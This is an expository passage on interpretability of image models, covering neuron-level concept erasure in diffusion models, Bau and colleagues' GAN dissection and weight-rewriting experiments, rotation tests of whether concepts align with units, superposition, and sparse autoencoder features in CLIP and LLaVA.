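Many newer image generators are diffusion models, usually guided by a text prompt. Researchers switch off parts of these models too, often to stop them from producing a particular object or an artist's style. They call many of these parts "neurons", but few are units in the sense of a single convolutional channel.

*Cones* (2023) uses "neuron" for an individual weight tied to one subject, such as a particular pet or toy. In *Pruning for Robust Concept Erasing in Diffusion Models* (2024), neurons are outputs that follow the last convolution in each block of the network, which are much closer to channels. Other methods act on larger parts. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) describes earlier work that switches off neurons in the layers where the prompt influences the picture, or retrains whole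 blocks.

*ConceptPrune* (2024) finds the weights for a style by comparing prompts such as "a cat in Van Gogh style" and "a cat". It scores the weights in one layer of each block by how much they contribute under each prompt. It then sets to zero the weights that are among the most important for the first prompt and score higher for it than for the second. This should remove the style but keep the cat. Scoring the weights during only the first denoising steps was enough to do this.

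*Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (2026) reports the clearest test of whether such neurons are necessary. The researchers identified 23 neurons for Van Gogh's style in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and set them to zero. This removed the style but also changed pictures of unrelated concepts, so the neurons were not specific to the style. The researchers also switched off 14 neurons they had identified for dogs. The model could still produce dogs, so those neurons were not necessary for the concept. The researchers concluded that switching neurons off does not reliably remove a concept, so they retrain the selected neurons instead.

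*Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) suggests a possible reason why turning neurons down can have little effect. In a small demonstration, halving the weights in the layers that connect the prompt to the picture hardly changed the generated cats. Slightly rotating all the neurons' weights, which changes the weights' direction but not their size, clearly altered the cats. But halving all the weights keeps their proportions the same, so the demonstration doesn't show the effect of removing a single neuron.

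Some recent work scales learned features instead of neurons. *DifFRACT* (2026) does this in the image model FLUX. For ten of the experiments, annotators compared pictures with and without the change, not knowing which was which. This guards against a weakness of several studies above, in which the researchers judged whether their own edits had worked.

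## Context in generated scenes

A user of the painting program can add a door to a church wall but not to the sky above it. The brush changes the same units in both places, so the difference must come from the rest of the activations.

### A door at every position

Bau and colleagues measured this in their 2020 study, using the church generator from which they had removed trees. They took the 20 units of layer 4 with the highest IoU for doors and set each to its top-1% threshold at one position, leaving the other 492 units unchanged. They repeated this at every position of the 8 by 8 grid in 10,000 generated churches, for a total of 640,000 edits, and counted the new door pixels with the segmentation model.

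Doors appeared easily on buildings, especially where there was already a window, and almost never in trees or sky. The same edit produced different doors, each with a size and style that fitted its building.

An earlier version of the experiment, in *GAN Dissection*, gave the same pattern. Bau and colleagues chose the 20 units by searching for the largest causal effect and forced each one to the average value it takes at doors. The pattern therefore doesn't depend on one way of choosing the units or one forced value. Brick walls were also good places for a door, but most positions produced no door. The edit could also enlarge a door the church already had, so some of the added door pixels belong to existing doors.

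### Following the signal through the later layers

A change in layer 4 passes through 11 more layers before it reaches the picture. To see what happens on the way, Bau and colleagues switched on the door units at a sample of positions and compared the activations of every later layer with and without the edit. They divided each unit's change by that unit's average size, so that units with large activations would not dominate. For a layer *l* with *n* units, the measure is roughly

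$$D_l = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{u} \frac{\text{mean}_p\,|a'_u(p) - a_u(p)|}{\text{mean}\,|a_u|}$$

where *a* is the activation without the edit and *a′* the activation with it.

The small change in layer 4 grows as it passes through the network and peaks at layer 12. How much it grows depends on where in the scene it starts. In layer 14, the change is stronger near a building than near trees or sky.

In *On the Units of GANs*, Bau and colleagues conclude that later layers can "veto" a door that doesn't suit its context. They say they can't explain why a door can't be inserted in the sky or how the later layers suppress the signal.

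The door's trace could be weaker because something in the later layers cancels it, as the word "veto" suggests, or because the door signal lacks support from other signals. For example, a simplified unit in a later layer might add a door signal to a building signal, subtract 5 and replace a negative result with zero. If the edit raises the door signal from 0 to 4, the unit's output rises from 0 to 2 on a wall, where the building signal is 3. In the sky, where the building signal is 0, the output stays at 0 even though no other signal cancels the door signal.

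Two further edits, neither of which Bau and colleagues report, could distinguish between these explanations. If sky units cancel the door, switching them off at the same position should let the door appear. If the door lacks support, switching on some building units should work better.

It is also unclear how much of this "context" lies in the surroundings. In *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020) rendered small patches of a generator's activations without their neighbours. From layer 4 onwards in a Progressive GAN, a patch usually produced the same object alone as it did in the full picture. So most of the information about what to draw at a position seems to be stored at that position. When the door units are switched on in the sky, the other 492 units at that position keep their sky values, and the conflict may be between these two groups of units rather than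 between the door and its surroundings.

Neighbouring positions probably also affect whether a door appears. When Bau and colleagues searched for causal door units, they left out positions where no door would appear even with all 512 units set to their door values. Setting every unit leaves no sky values at that position to conflict with the door, so whatever prevents the door must be elsewhere in the picture.

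### Doors that the measurement might miss

The door counts rely on a segmentation model trained on photographs, in which doors are in walls. The model mislabels distorted pictures, and it could also fail to detect a well-formed door in the sky because of its location.

Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, tested a segmentation model of the same design, trained on the same collection of labelled scenes. They erased one object from a photograph, filled the hole and checked the labels of everything else. Erasing a car noticeably changed the accuracy of the road labels in 21% of cases and of the sidewalk labels in 22%. For pillows, erasing the most influential other object noticeably changed accuracy in 53% of cases. In unedited photographs, the model's IoU for sidewalks was 67% with a car present and 40% without one. These tests concern missing context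 rather than wrong context, but a model that labels sidewalks badly without cars could well fail on a door without a wall.

The tracing result answers much of this objection, because it comes from the generator's activations and doesn't involve the segmentation model. Bau and colleagues also plotted insertions that had a visible effect separately from those that didn't. If the generator were drawing complete doors in the sky that the segmentation model missed, the trace there should be about as strong as on a wall, but it is weaker. Some trace remains, however, and an average over sampled positions can't rule out an occasional faint or misshapen door, so it is safer to read "almost never" as a description of the pattern than as an exact rate.

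Because doors and windows look alike, the segmentation model could also make the opposite mistake and label a window as a door after the edit has altered it slightly. This would inflate the result for windows, where doors seemed easiest to add.

### What the experiment says about doors

Another objection is that the forced activations combine door values in 20 units with sky in the other 492, which is unusual. Training adjusts the later layers to handle the activations that the earlier layers produce, and a well-trained generator presumably almost never activates its door units in the middle of the sky. The 20 door values are probably not unusual together, since many of these units should be high at once wherever the generator makes a door.

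If so, the first four layers are probably the main reason ordinary pictures have no doors in the sky, because they don't activate the door units there. The insertion experiment shows only how the later layers respond to a state outside their normal range, and this response may be a by-product of training rather than a rule that training enforced. The simplified unit above, for example, would fail to draw a door in the sky even if training had never penalised one.

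The result is still good evidence that how the generator makes doors depends on the rest of the scene. But this dependence reflects a regularity in the training photographs, and it requires no knowledge of what doors are, such as that people walk through them. Church photographs show doors in walls and not in clouds, so a generator that reproduces their statistics would behave as Bau and colleagues observed.

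A better test would use places where a door would look plausible but be useless, such as in place of an upstairs window with no stairs or balcony. The published results group all windows together, so they can't show whether the generator adds doors less readily at upstairs windows. Windows and doors are both framed openings in a wall, and that similarity is enough to explain why the generator adds doors more readily where there are windows.

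### Objects that resist removal

Context also seems to affect which objects researchers can remove. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau and colleagues studied a generator of conference room pictures. For each of five kinds of object, they searched for 20 causal units, switched them off, and measured how many of the object's pixels disappeared from 1,000 pictures. Most of the people, curtains and windows disappeared. Tables and chairs became smaller and sparser but rarely disappeared.

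How easily an object can be removed can depend on the kind of scene. The researchers repeated the test for windows in generators of five kinds of scene. Windows were easy to remove from conference rooms, but in bedrooms they were as hard to remove as conference tables. In some scenes the windows became smaller or fewer, and in others similar-looking objects such as paintings replaced them.

Bau and colleagues suggest that the difficulty reflects how much variation the generator has learned to allow. A conference room must have chairs, whereas curtains are optional. They add that building codes require windows in bedrooms, and that the GAN seems to have learned this. But the generator can learn only how often windows appear in its training pictures, and a photograph of a bedroom needn't show the window that the law requires.

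A simpler explanation is that some objects depend on more than 20 units. Switching off 20 units would completely remove an object that depends equally on those 20, but only a third of an object that depends equally on 60. The large number of sofa units in the living room generator makes this plausible.

The search for units may add to the difference because it scores units on making an object appear as well as on making it disappear. The 20 units for chairs could therefore include some that are good at adding chairs but not necessary for the ones already present.

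The two explanations are compatible, because training has more opportunity to form units for an object that appears in nearly every picture. Switching off every unit that contributes to tables, not just 20, could separate them. If units that normally do something else then produced tables, this would support the idea that the scene requires them. Without that test, the simpler explanation, that the generator has more units for tables, is enough for the conference room results. The number of units also explains the bedroom windows if bedroom generators have more window units than conference room generators do, which should be easy to check.

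### Walls behind the trees

When a wall appears behind a removed tree, the generator may have computed it in advance, as Bau and colleagues believe, or its later layers may have extended the neighbouring wall into the gap. Rendering patches without their neighbours gave results that make the first explanation more likely. If layer 4 mostly stores what to draw at each position, the units left on at the tree's position may already contain the wall. But no units were switched off in those patches, and layer 4 is the earliest layer in this generator for which the finding holds. A direct test would be to set the tree units to zero in the patch where the tree stood and render that patch alone, because any wall that still appeared could not have come from the neighbours.

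Even then, the hidden wall need not be part of a complete building. The generator may activate some wall units wherever a church is likely, including behind trees, because churches usually stand there in the photographs. *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* includes a related edit that removes trees in front of buildings but still lets the generator draw trees beside them. Trees and buildings are therefore separable to some extent, but the paper demonstrates this edit only with examples.

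### Rewriting a rule

Switching on units changes one picture at a time. *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* describes how to change the generator's weights so that every later picture follows a new rule. *A Survey on Leveraging Pre-trained Generative Adversarial Networks* (2022) presents the failed attempt to add a door to the sky as a motive for this work. If a generator has learned rules about where objects go, it should be possible to find and change one of them.

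Bau and colleagues treat a convolutional layer as a memory that links keys to values. A key, *k*, is the list of activations at one position of the layer's input, such as the 512 numbers at the top of a tower. The value, *v*, is the small pattern of output activations that the layer produces from it, and the weights *W* connect the two:

$$v \approx W k$$

Suppose the key for a tower top, *k*<sub>\*</sub>, currently leads to a dome and should lead to a tree. The new weights must give the tree for this key while changing the layer's other outputs as little as possible. In the linear case, the solution is

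$$W_1 = W_0 + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T$$

Here *C* summarises how the activations vary together over many pictures, and *Λ* is the change needed in the output. For any other key *k*, the output changes by

$$(W_1 - W_0)\,k = \Lambda\,(k_*^T C^{-1} k)$$

The edit adds the same pattern at every position, scaled by how well the activations there match the chosen key. Positions that resemble a tower top receive the full change, and positions with a match near zero stay as they were. Real layers also contain nonlinear steps, so the researchers find *Λ* by gradient descent while restricting the change to the same direction.

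To make an edit, a user copies an object from one generated picture, pastes it into another and marks a few similar places where the change should apply. After a user pasted a hat onto one horse and marked the heads of four others, the generator put hats on horses of many shapes and poses. According to the researchers, its training photographs contained no horses with hats.

In a larger test, the researchers changed domes into pointed spires or trees in a StyleGAN2 generator of churches and measured the results on 10,000 pictures. The table compares this method with ordinary retraining on the same examples. "Change elsewhere" is the distance between the old and new pictures outside the domes, computed from a classifier's activations, where 0 means no difference.

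| Weights changed | Domes to spires: dome pixels changed | Change elsewhere | Domes to trees: dome pixels changed | Change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, limited directions | 92.0% | 0.02 | 48.7% | 0.03 |
| One layer, any direction | 80.7% | 0.29 | 41.3% | 0.45 |
| Whole generator | 41.2% | 0.36 | 10.2% | 0.31 |

The limited edit changed more of the domes and less of everything else. The 92% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the segmentation model only has to label the pixels as part of a building instead of a dome, and doesn't have to identify a spire. The tree figure could be too low, since a model that relies on context may not recognise a tree growing out of a tower. The edits also made the pictures somewhat less realistic. In side-by-side comparisons with the spire pictures, raters judged the unmodified picture more realistic 63.8% of the time.

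The same method removed most of the watermarks that this generator had learned from stock photographs. Out of 1,000 pictures, 64 had a visible watermark in the middle and 26 had one at the bottom. Switching off the 30 units that best matched the watermarks removed all the ones in the middle but left six at the bottom. Switching off 60 units left four and began to distort the churches. An edit along one direction removed all the watermarks and changed little else.

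Bau and colleagues changed a relation between distant objects in the Progressive GAN for kitchens. In the original generator, adding a window to a wall also adds a reflection to a shiny tabletop, even though the edit doesn't touch the table. They generated 15 kitchens with and without bright windows, swapped the bright and dim reflections to make the target, and looked for a single direction that would produce the swap. Layer 6 gave the best result. In the edited generator, adding a window makes the tabletop darker.

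The rule that windows brighten tables is the clearest case of context in these generators, because the conflict can't be between units at the same position. The rule need not involve much of the physics of light, since changing one layer along one direction reverses it, and the generator still produces kitchens, but with windows that darken tables. The evidence is only example pictures, so it is unclear how often either the original rule or its reverse holds.

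The success of these edits suggests that a generator can draw more than its usual arrangements. The church generator could already draw trees and towers, and a small change to its weights made it draw them joined together. *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (2021) applies the same approach to classifiers, for example to help one recognise vehicles with wooden wheels.

### Objects that go missing

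A generator can also depart from its training pictures by leaving things out. In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) ran a segmentation model on 10,000 generated pictures and 10,000 photographs and compared the area covered by each of 336 kinds of object. The Progressive GAN for churches produced too few people, cars and fences. Pictures from the one for living rooms lacked coffee tables and ottomans.

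To summarise the differences, the researchers applied the FID formula to these areas instead of to a classifier's features. For bedrooms, an older GAN scored 428.4, the Progressive GAN 85.2 and StyleGAN 22.6. StyleGAN was much closer to the real photographs than the other two, but still measurably different, since two random samples of real bedroom photographs differed by only 5.57. Its images had too few doors, wardrobes and people.

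Such counts can't distinguish a missing person from one so distorted that the segmentation model fails to recognise it. The researchers therefore took photographs that contain the missing objects and asked how closely the generator could reproduce them. Searching for a random vector that gives the right picture works poorly in a deep generator, so they searched for activations in an intermediate layer instead. If *G*<sub>f</sub> stands for the later layers and *x* for the photograph, they looked for

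$$r^{*} = \arg\min_{r}\; \ell\big(G_f(r),\, x\big)$$

where *ℓ* measures the difference between two pictures. Every picture that the whole generator can make is also one that its later layers can make, so anything beyond the later layers is beyond the generator.

The search almost perfectly recovered pictures that the generator had made. When it was run on photographs, the reconstruction showed the church without the large human figures, rather than blurring or deforming them. In another example, the bedroom generator turned a dining table with a white cloth into something like a bed with a white sheet, the nearest thing that belongs in a bedroom.

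The result shows that the generator doesn't draw large figures when its activations stay close to normal. Bau and colleagues conclude that it can't draw what is missing, which is a little too strong, because the search also penalised activations far from those the early layers normally produce. Some unusual activations might still produce a person, just as a small change to the weights can put a hat on a horse.

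The church generator omits people more than it omits fountains, although people are more common in the training photographs. Bau and colleagues leave the reason open. Part of it may be that people are hard to draw. A discriminator can detect a badly drawn person, but a church with nobody in front of it looks real. If so, the objects the generator includes in a scene would depend partly on what it can draw well, not only on what the photographs contain.

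*Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares natural pictures with those from four popular newer generators, using features from a sparse autoencoder instead of a fixed list of objects. It finds that these generators also suppress some concepts, and that they exaggerate others.

### Prompts that contradict the usual context

Text-to-image generators can be asked directly for an object in a place where it doesn't usually appear. Huberman, Patashnik and colleagues (2025) tested two such diffusion models, FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3, in *Image Generation from Contextually Contradictory Prompts*. When asked for a butterfly in a beehive, a model often puts the butterfly on a flower. The model associates butterflies with flowers, so it replaces the hive with a flower even though a butterfly could be in a beehive.

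Another model, GPT-4o, scored each picture from 20 to 100 on how well it matched its prompt. The researchers' own method changes the prompt while the picture is forming.

| Prompts | Stable Diffusion 3 | FLUX | FLUX with changing prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, ordinary prompts | – | 93.5 | 93.1 |
| 500 prompts that defy common sense | 82.6 | 78.9 | 85.1 |
| The 100 hardest of these | 55.7 | 44.3 | 62.1 |
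| 40 prompts with contradictory context | 57.5 | 57.2 | 66.2 |

The lowest scores are partly due to the researchers choosing those 100 prompts for their difficulty. The 500 unselected prompts are a fairer test. Both models handle most unusual combinations reasonably well, though FLUX scores about 15 points lower than on simple prompts. Some of that drop may come from more complicated prompts rather than the strange context.

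Diffusion models settle a picture's layout in early steps and add detail in later ones, which helps to explain the failures. For "a howling wolf and a flying bat at midday", FLUX produced night and a moon in the first steps, and the later steps did not undo them. When Huberman and colleagues began with a prompt for a dog and a bird, then switched to the full prompt, the daylight stayed and the animals became a wolf and a bat. Starting with a rat in place of the bat didn't work, because rats don't fly and the early layout left no room for anything in the air.

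In the church GAN, the layers after the edit failed to turn the door signal into a door. In FLUX, the first steps produce the usual setting before the unusual details have had much effect. The two experiments also test different things, since a prompt passes through the whole model in the normal way, whereas forcing units creates a state that the generator may never reach by itself. The prompt results avoid this weakness and still show the model adding objects' usual surroundings, but they don't show which units or directions are responsible. Huberman and colleagues looked instead at attention maps, which indicate how strongly each word influences each part of the picture. In a picture of a howling wolf, the word "howling" influenced the moon as well as the mouth.

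## Single units compared with combinations of units

Bau and colleagues' painting program needs 20 units to make a door, and removing one unit from a classifier rarely changes its overall accuracy much, so perhaps the single unit is the wrong thing to study. A layer with 512 units produces 512 numbers at each position, which we can treat as a point in a space with one axis per unit. Every weighted combination of units is a direction in that space. If concepts can lie along any direction, there is no reason to look for them along the axes, which correspond to single units.

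In *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues compared the images that scored highest on single units with those that scored highest on random combinations of units. In both cases, the top images seemed to have something in common, so the researchers concluded that units in late layers are no easier to interpret than random combinations of them.

### The rotation test

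In 2017, Bau and colleagues tested whether random combinations of units match concepts as well as single units do. They used the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes, which has 256 units. At every position, they applied the same random rotation, which turns the space without stretching it, to the 256 activations, so that each new channel was a combination of the original units. They then ran network dissection on the rotated channels and found that these matched 80% fewer distinct concepts than the original units. Partial rotations caused smaller drops, which grew as the axes turned further.

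The rotation costs the classifier no accuracy, because the rest of the network can reverse it. If *f*(*x*) is the layer's output and *g* stands for all the later layers, then

$$g(f(x)) = g(Q^T r), \qquad r = Q f(x)$$

where *Q*<sup>T</sup> turns the space back. To see how the labels can disappear while the answers stay the same, take a layer with only two units, *a* for trees and *b* for lamps, and rotate it:

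$$r_1 = 0.8a + 0.6b \qquad\qquad r_2 = -0.6a + 0.8b$$

Suppose the next layer uses 2*a* − *b* as evidence for "park". This equals *r*<sub>1</sub> − 2*r*<sub>2</sub> in terms of the rotated channels.

| Position shows | *a* | *b* | *r*<sub>1</sub> | *r*<sub>2</sub> | 2*a* − *b* | *r*<sub>1</sub> − 2*r*<sub>2</sub> |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 10 | 0 | 8 | −6 | 20 | 20 |
| Lamp | 0 | 10 | 6 | 8 | −10 | −10 |
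| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The evidence for "park" is the same in every row, but *r*<sub>1</sub> is now high for both trees and lamps. A fainter tree, with *a* = 7, gives *r*<sub>1</sub> = 5.6, less than the 6 from a strong lamp, so no threshold on *r*<sub>1</sub> separates trees from lamps. The other channel, *r*<sub>2</sub>, is positive only for lamps, so it would keep its label.

With two units, *r*<sub>1</sub> could still pass the 4% cut-off for trees, because trees would fill about half of its mask. In a layer of 256 units, each random channel combines many more units. The squares of its weights add up to 1, so a typical weight is 1/16, and a tree unit with an activation of 10 changes the channel by only about 0.6. If the other 255 units vary independently with a standard deviation of 2, their weighted sum also has a standard deviation of about 2, which makes the tree unit's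 effect hard to detect.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Szegedy and colleagues looked only at the images that activated each mixture most. Those images can look alike even if the mixture is also active on many other things, which would lower its IoU. The rotated channels matched about a fifth as many concepts as the units did, so random directions aren't meaningless, but a drop that large is hard to explain if concepts are spread evenly over all directions. Bau and colleagues conclude that training tends to line concepts up with units, and that a network's accuracy doesn't depend on this alignment.

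### Removing random directions

The rotation test concerns labels. In their 2018 ablation study, Zhou and colleagues asked whether a classifier also depends on its units more than on other directions. Removing a direction *v* of length 1 from a list of activations *a* gives

$$a' = a - (v \cdot a)\,v$$

If *v* lies along a unit's axis, removing the direction *v* sets that unit to zero and leaves the others unchanged. If *v* is random, removing it changes every unit slightly. The researchers rotated the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet and a late layer of a ResNet-18, set one rotated channel to zero, and rotated back. Removing a unit generally reduced accuracy on the worst-affected class more than removing a random direction did. It also reduced overall accuracy more, but by a tiny margin.

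A rotation preserves a layer's total squared activation, so removing a single unit takes away the same amount on average as removing a random direction. However, some units are much more active than others, while random directions differ less in activity because each combines a little of every unit. The most damaging units may therefore do more harm partly because they are more active. We doubt that this explains the whole difference, since removing a generally active unit should hurt many classes a little, but the losses were mainly in a few classes related to what the unit responds to.

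### Why ReLU favours single units

ReLU is the step in which a unit replaces a negative result with zero. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, argue that it may be what makes unit axes special. They looked for all the invertible matrices *A* that have a partner *B* such that, for every input *x*,

$$\text{ReLU}(A x) = B\,\text{ReLU}(x)$$

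With such a pair, we could transform a layer before its ReLU and compensate afterwards without changing what the network computes. Any invertible matrix would qualify if the layer had no ReLU, but with ReLU, only matrices that reorder the units and multiply each by a positive number do.

The rotation from the example above shows why others fail. The ReLU turns both (5, −5) and (5, −10) into (5, 0), so later layers receive the same values for both. If we rotate first, the inputs become (1, −7) and (−2, −11), and the ReLU turns them into (1, 0) and (0, 0). No matrix *B* can turn (5, 0) into both of these. In the 2017 test, Bau and colleagues rotated the activations after the ReLU, so nothing was lost.

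Replacing units with rotated mixtures would therefore change what the layer computes. This makes it plausible that concepts end up aligned with units, but doesn't prove that they must. To test the idea, Godfrey and colleagues repeated the rotation experiment on networks trained on ImageNet. Rotation reduced the number of labelled units in an ordinary ResNet-50, but not in a ResNet-50 trained without the ReLU at the end of each block. The number rose in a ConvNeXt, which also has no activation function at the end of each block.

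These results fit the explanation, but both networks without the ReLU had far fewer labelled units to begin with. Removing the ReLU seems to bring units and mixtures to about the same level by making units harder to label.

Godfrey and colleagues also tested whether separately trained networks have the same units. They connected the early layers of one small CIFAR-10 classifier to the later layers of another with the same design but different starting weights. A connecting layer that could mix the channels freely restored nearly all of the original accuracy of about 91%. One that could only reorder and rescale channels lost more accuracy, though the loss was less than 10 percentage points at every layer tested except one. Much of what the two networks have in common is therefore found in individual units, but some of it appears only in combinations of units.

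The argument that ReLU gives single units a special status does not apply to the main stream of values that a vision transformer passes from layer to layer, because no ReLU acts on that stream. We may therefore learn little about the channels of VGG-16 from a comparison in which transformer units do badly.

### Weighted sets of units for known concepts

Even if units are better than random mixtures, a well-chosen mixture may be better than any unit. Fong and Vedaldi (2018) looked for such mixtures in *Net2Vec*. For each concept *c*, they learned a weight *w* for every unit of a layer and combined the units' thresholded maps:

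$$M_c(p) = \text{sigmoid}\Big(\sum_u w_{u,c}\,[a_u(p) > T_u]\Big)$$

The bracket is 1 where the unit exceeds its threshold and 0 elsewhere, and the sigmoid turns the sum into a probability that position *p* shows the concept. They fitted the weights on pictures in which people had marked the concept. Network dissection corresponds to the special case with only one non-zero weight.

Fong and Vedaldi found that most concepts need several units and that many units contribute to several concepts. On the pictures used for fitting, a weighted combination always matches a concept at least as well as the best single unit, because the method can put all its weight on that unit. Only new pictures therefore give a fair comparison. A good fit shows only that the layer contains information about the concept. The classifier may never use that combination, so a combination needs an ablation test as much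 as a single unit does.

### More features than units

Some units that contribute to several concepts are polysemantic, meaning they respond strongly to unrelated things. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) shows a unit in CLIP, a network trained on captioned pictures, that is active for objects ranging from cellphones to rulers.

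A common explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units by giving each feature its own combination of units. Elhage and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Toy Models of Superposition* by training very small networks on artificial data. The networks stored the extra features when each feature was rarely active.

Four units are enough to show how this works. Let each of six features switch on a different pair of units:

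| Feature | Units switched on | Activations |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 and 2 | (1, 1, 0, 0) |
| Car | 1 and 3 | (1, 0, 1, 0) |
| Lamp | 1 and 4 | (1, 0, 0, 1) |
| Tree | 2 and 3 | (0, 1, 1, 0) |
| Boat | 2 and 4 | (0, 1, 0, 1) |
| Sofa | 3 and 4 | (0, 0, 1, 1) |

Unit 1 is active for dogs, cars and lamps. If these are equally common, labelling the unit as a detector for any one of them is wrong two out of three times that it is active. The next layer can still identify a dog by computing ReLU(*a*<sub>1</sub> + *a*<sub>2</sub> − 1), which is 1 for a dog and 0 for each of the other five.

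This fails when features occur together. If a dog and a sofa share a position, all four units are on, and the same calculation gives a positive result for all six features. A layer of 512 units has 130,816 pairs, but it could use only a small fraction of them before such false positives became common. Superposition therefore works best for features that seldom appear together.

### How a sparse autoencoder separates them

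Net2Vec requires someone to name and mark each concept first. Researchers can look for feature directions without labels by using a sparse autoencoder (SAE). They run many pictures through the network they want to study, store the activations of one layer, and train the SAE on those activations, leaving the original network unchanged.

Let *x* be one such list. The SAE's encoder turns it into a longer list *z* of feature values, and the decoder tries to rebuild *x* from them:

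$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}) \qquad\qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each column of *W*<sub>dec</sub> is the direction of one feature. In the standard version, described by Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1\big]$$

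The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the feature values, which penalizes using many features, and *λ* sets the strength of this penalty.

In the four-unit example, a dog produces (1, 1, 0, 0). Directions usually have length 1, so that the SAE can't reduce the penalty by making them longer. A single feature pointing along (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0) with a value of 1.41 rebuilds the dog's activations, at a penalty of 1.41*λ*. Four features that each copied one of the four units would rebuild the activations equally well, but two would have to be active, at a penalty of 2*λ*. Training therefore favours the dog feature, even without any dog labels.

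The same pressure can merge things that always occur together, since one feature for a bed with its pillow means fewer active features than one for each. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, list this as a known fault, along with splitting, in which several features each cover part of one concept. An SAE feature can therefore mix an object with its context, the same problem that makes units hard to label.

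Many newer SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the *K* largest feature values for each input (TopK), or the largest across a batch of inputs (BatchTopK). A Matryoshka SAE must also rebuild the activations from nested parts of its feature list, which encourages broad features early in the list and finer ones later.

To intervene on feature *k* of a sparse autoencoder, researchers change its value from *z*<sub>k</sub> to a chosen value *α* and decode the result. Because the decoder is linear, this shifts the reconstructed activations by (*α* − *z*<sub>k</sub>)*d*<sub>k</sub>, where *d*<sub>k</sub> is the feature's direction. Setting a single unit to a fixed value is the special case where *d*<sub>k</sub> lies along that unit's axis. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats the features of vision transformers as hypotheses that such interventions can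 test.

### Learned features and original units in CLIP

Pach and colleagues compared SAE features with the original units of a CLIP vision transformer. Their MonoSemanticity score measures how similar the pictures that activate a unit are to one another. They use a separate vision network to measure the similarity of every pair of pictures, then take a weighted average. Each pair's weight is the product of the unit's activations on the two pictures, after the activations are rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

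The best original unit scored 0.01 in each of the five layers tested. In an SAE with exactly as many features as the layer has units, the best feature scored between 0.57 and 0.86, depending on the layer and the type of SAE. With 64 times as many features, the best score was 1.00. In the last layer, about 90% of the features in a Matryoshka SAE with as many features as units scored higher than the original units.

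To check the score against human judgement, the researchers showed people the top 16 pictures for each of two units and asked which set looked more alike. The majority answer agreed with the score in 79.0% of cases. Agreement rose from 55.7% when the two units' scores differed by less than 0.1 to 93.5% when they differed by 0.8 to 0.9.

Part of the huge gap between units and features may come from how the score works. Suppose 16 of 1,000 pictures show very similar parrots, with a similarity of 0.9 for each pair, and all other pairs have a similarity of zero. A feature with a value of 1 on the parrots and 0 on everything else scores 0.9. A unit with a value of 1 on the parrots and 0.5 on everything else has the same top pictures but scores below 0.001, because unrelated pairs far outnumber parrot pairs. Units in a transformer's main stream can have negative as well as positive values, so after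 rescaling, a unit's value for a typical picture is probably well above zero.

The score should count activity on unrelated pictures, for the same reason that Gale and colleagues counted false alarms. But it can't distinguish a unit that responds equally to everything from one that is always active but responds clearly more to parrots. The original units also came from CLIP's main stream, where no ReLU sets individual units apart from combinations of them. A channel in a convolutional network would probably score better, because it is zero in many places.

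### Changing what a model reports

Pach and colleagues also changed single features and measured the effect on LLaVA, a language model that receives pictures through CLIP. They gave it a blank white picture and asked for a love poem. When they raised a feature for pencils, the poem drifted towards pencils and was eventually only about them. When they forced a knife feature to negative values, the model left the knives out of its description of a cutting board but still described the strawberries.

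In a larger test, they asked LLaVA to name the content of a picture in one word, then compared that word with the 16 pictures that most activated the changed feature. On a similarity scale where random pairs of pictures and class names score 0.185 and correct pairs 0.283, the results were:

| Input | Without the change | One feature forced to a high value |
|---|---|---|
| White picture, 1,000 features | 0.212 | 0.259 |
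| 1,000 ImageNet pictures, 10 features | 0.211 | 0.263 |

The change covers about half the distance between random and correct pairs. This is good evidence that the features affect the output in the expected direction. It doesn't show that they work better than units, because the experiment compared changing the features with no intervention, rather than with forcing a CLIP unit to a high value.

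### Tests with known changes to the picture

The images that activate a feature can look alike because of what surrounds the object, so Klotz and colleagues built pairs of pictures that differ in one respect. In one set, an image editor changes an attribute of a bird, for example by making a plain breast spotted. In another, it removes an object from a street or room and leaves the rest of the scene.

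They first matched features of CLIP and DINOv2 to attributes that people had annotated, treating each feature as simply on or off. Combining up to three features matched the attributes better than using one, so an SAE doesn't do away with the need for combinations. Then they checked how the matched features responded to the edits:

$$\text{score} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

Here Δ<sub>add</sub> is the average change in the features for the added attribute, and Δ<sub>rem</sub> is the average change for the removed one. If the "spotted" features switch on in 60% of the pairs and the "plain" features switch off in 50%, the score is 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, out of a possible 2.

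Trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) scored clearly above zero, while an untrained SAE and random activations scored close to zero. By contrast, the MonoSemanticity score, averaged over all features, was nearly the same for all three. This weakens the score as evidence that SAEs learn real concepts through training, although Pach and colleagues designed it to assess features one at a time.

Larger SAEs often matched the annotations better but responded less reliably to the edits, so Klotz and colleagues recommend a moderate size. On the bird attributes, all the SAEs matched the annotations much less closely than a simple classifier fitted to the original activations using labels. Such a classifier is similar to Net2Vec. If we already know which concept we want and have labelled pictures of it, a fitted combination is probably the better tool.

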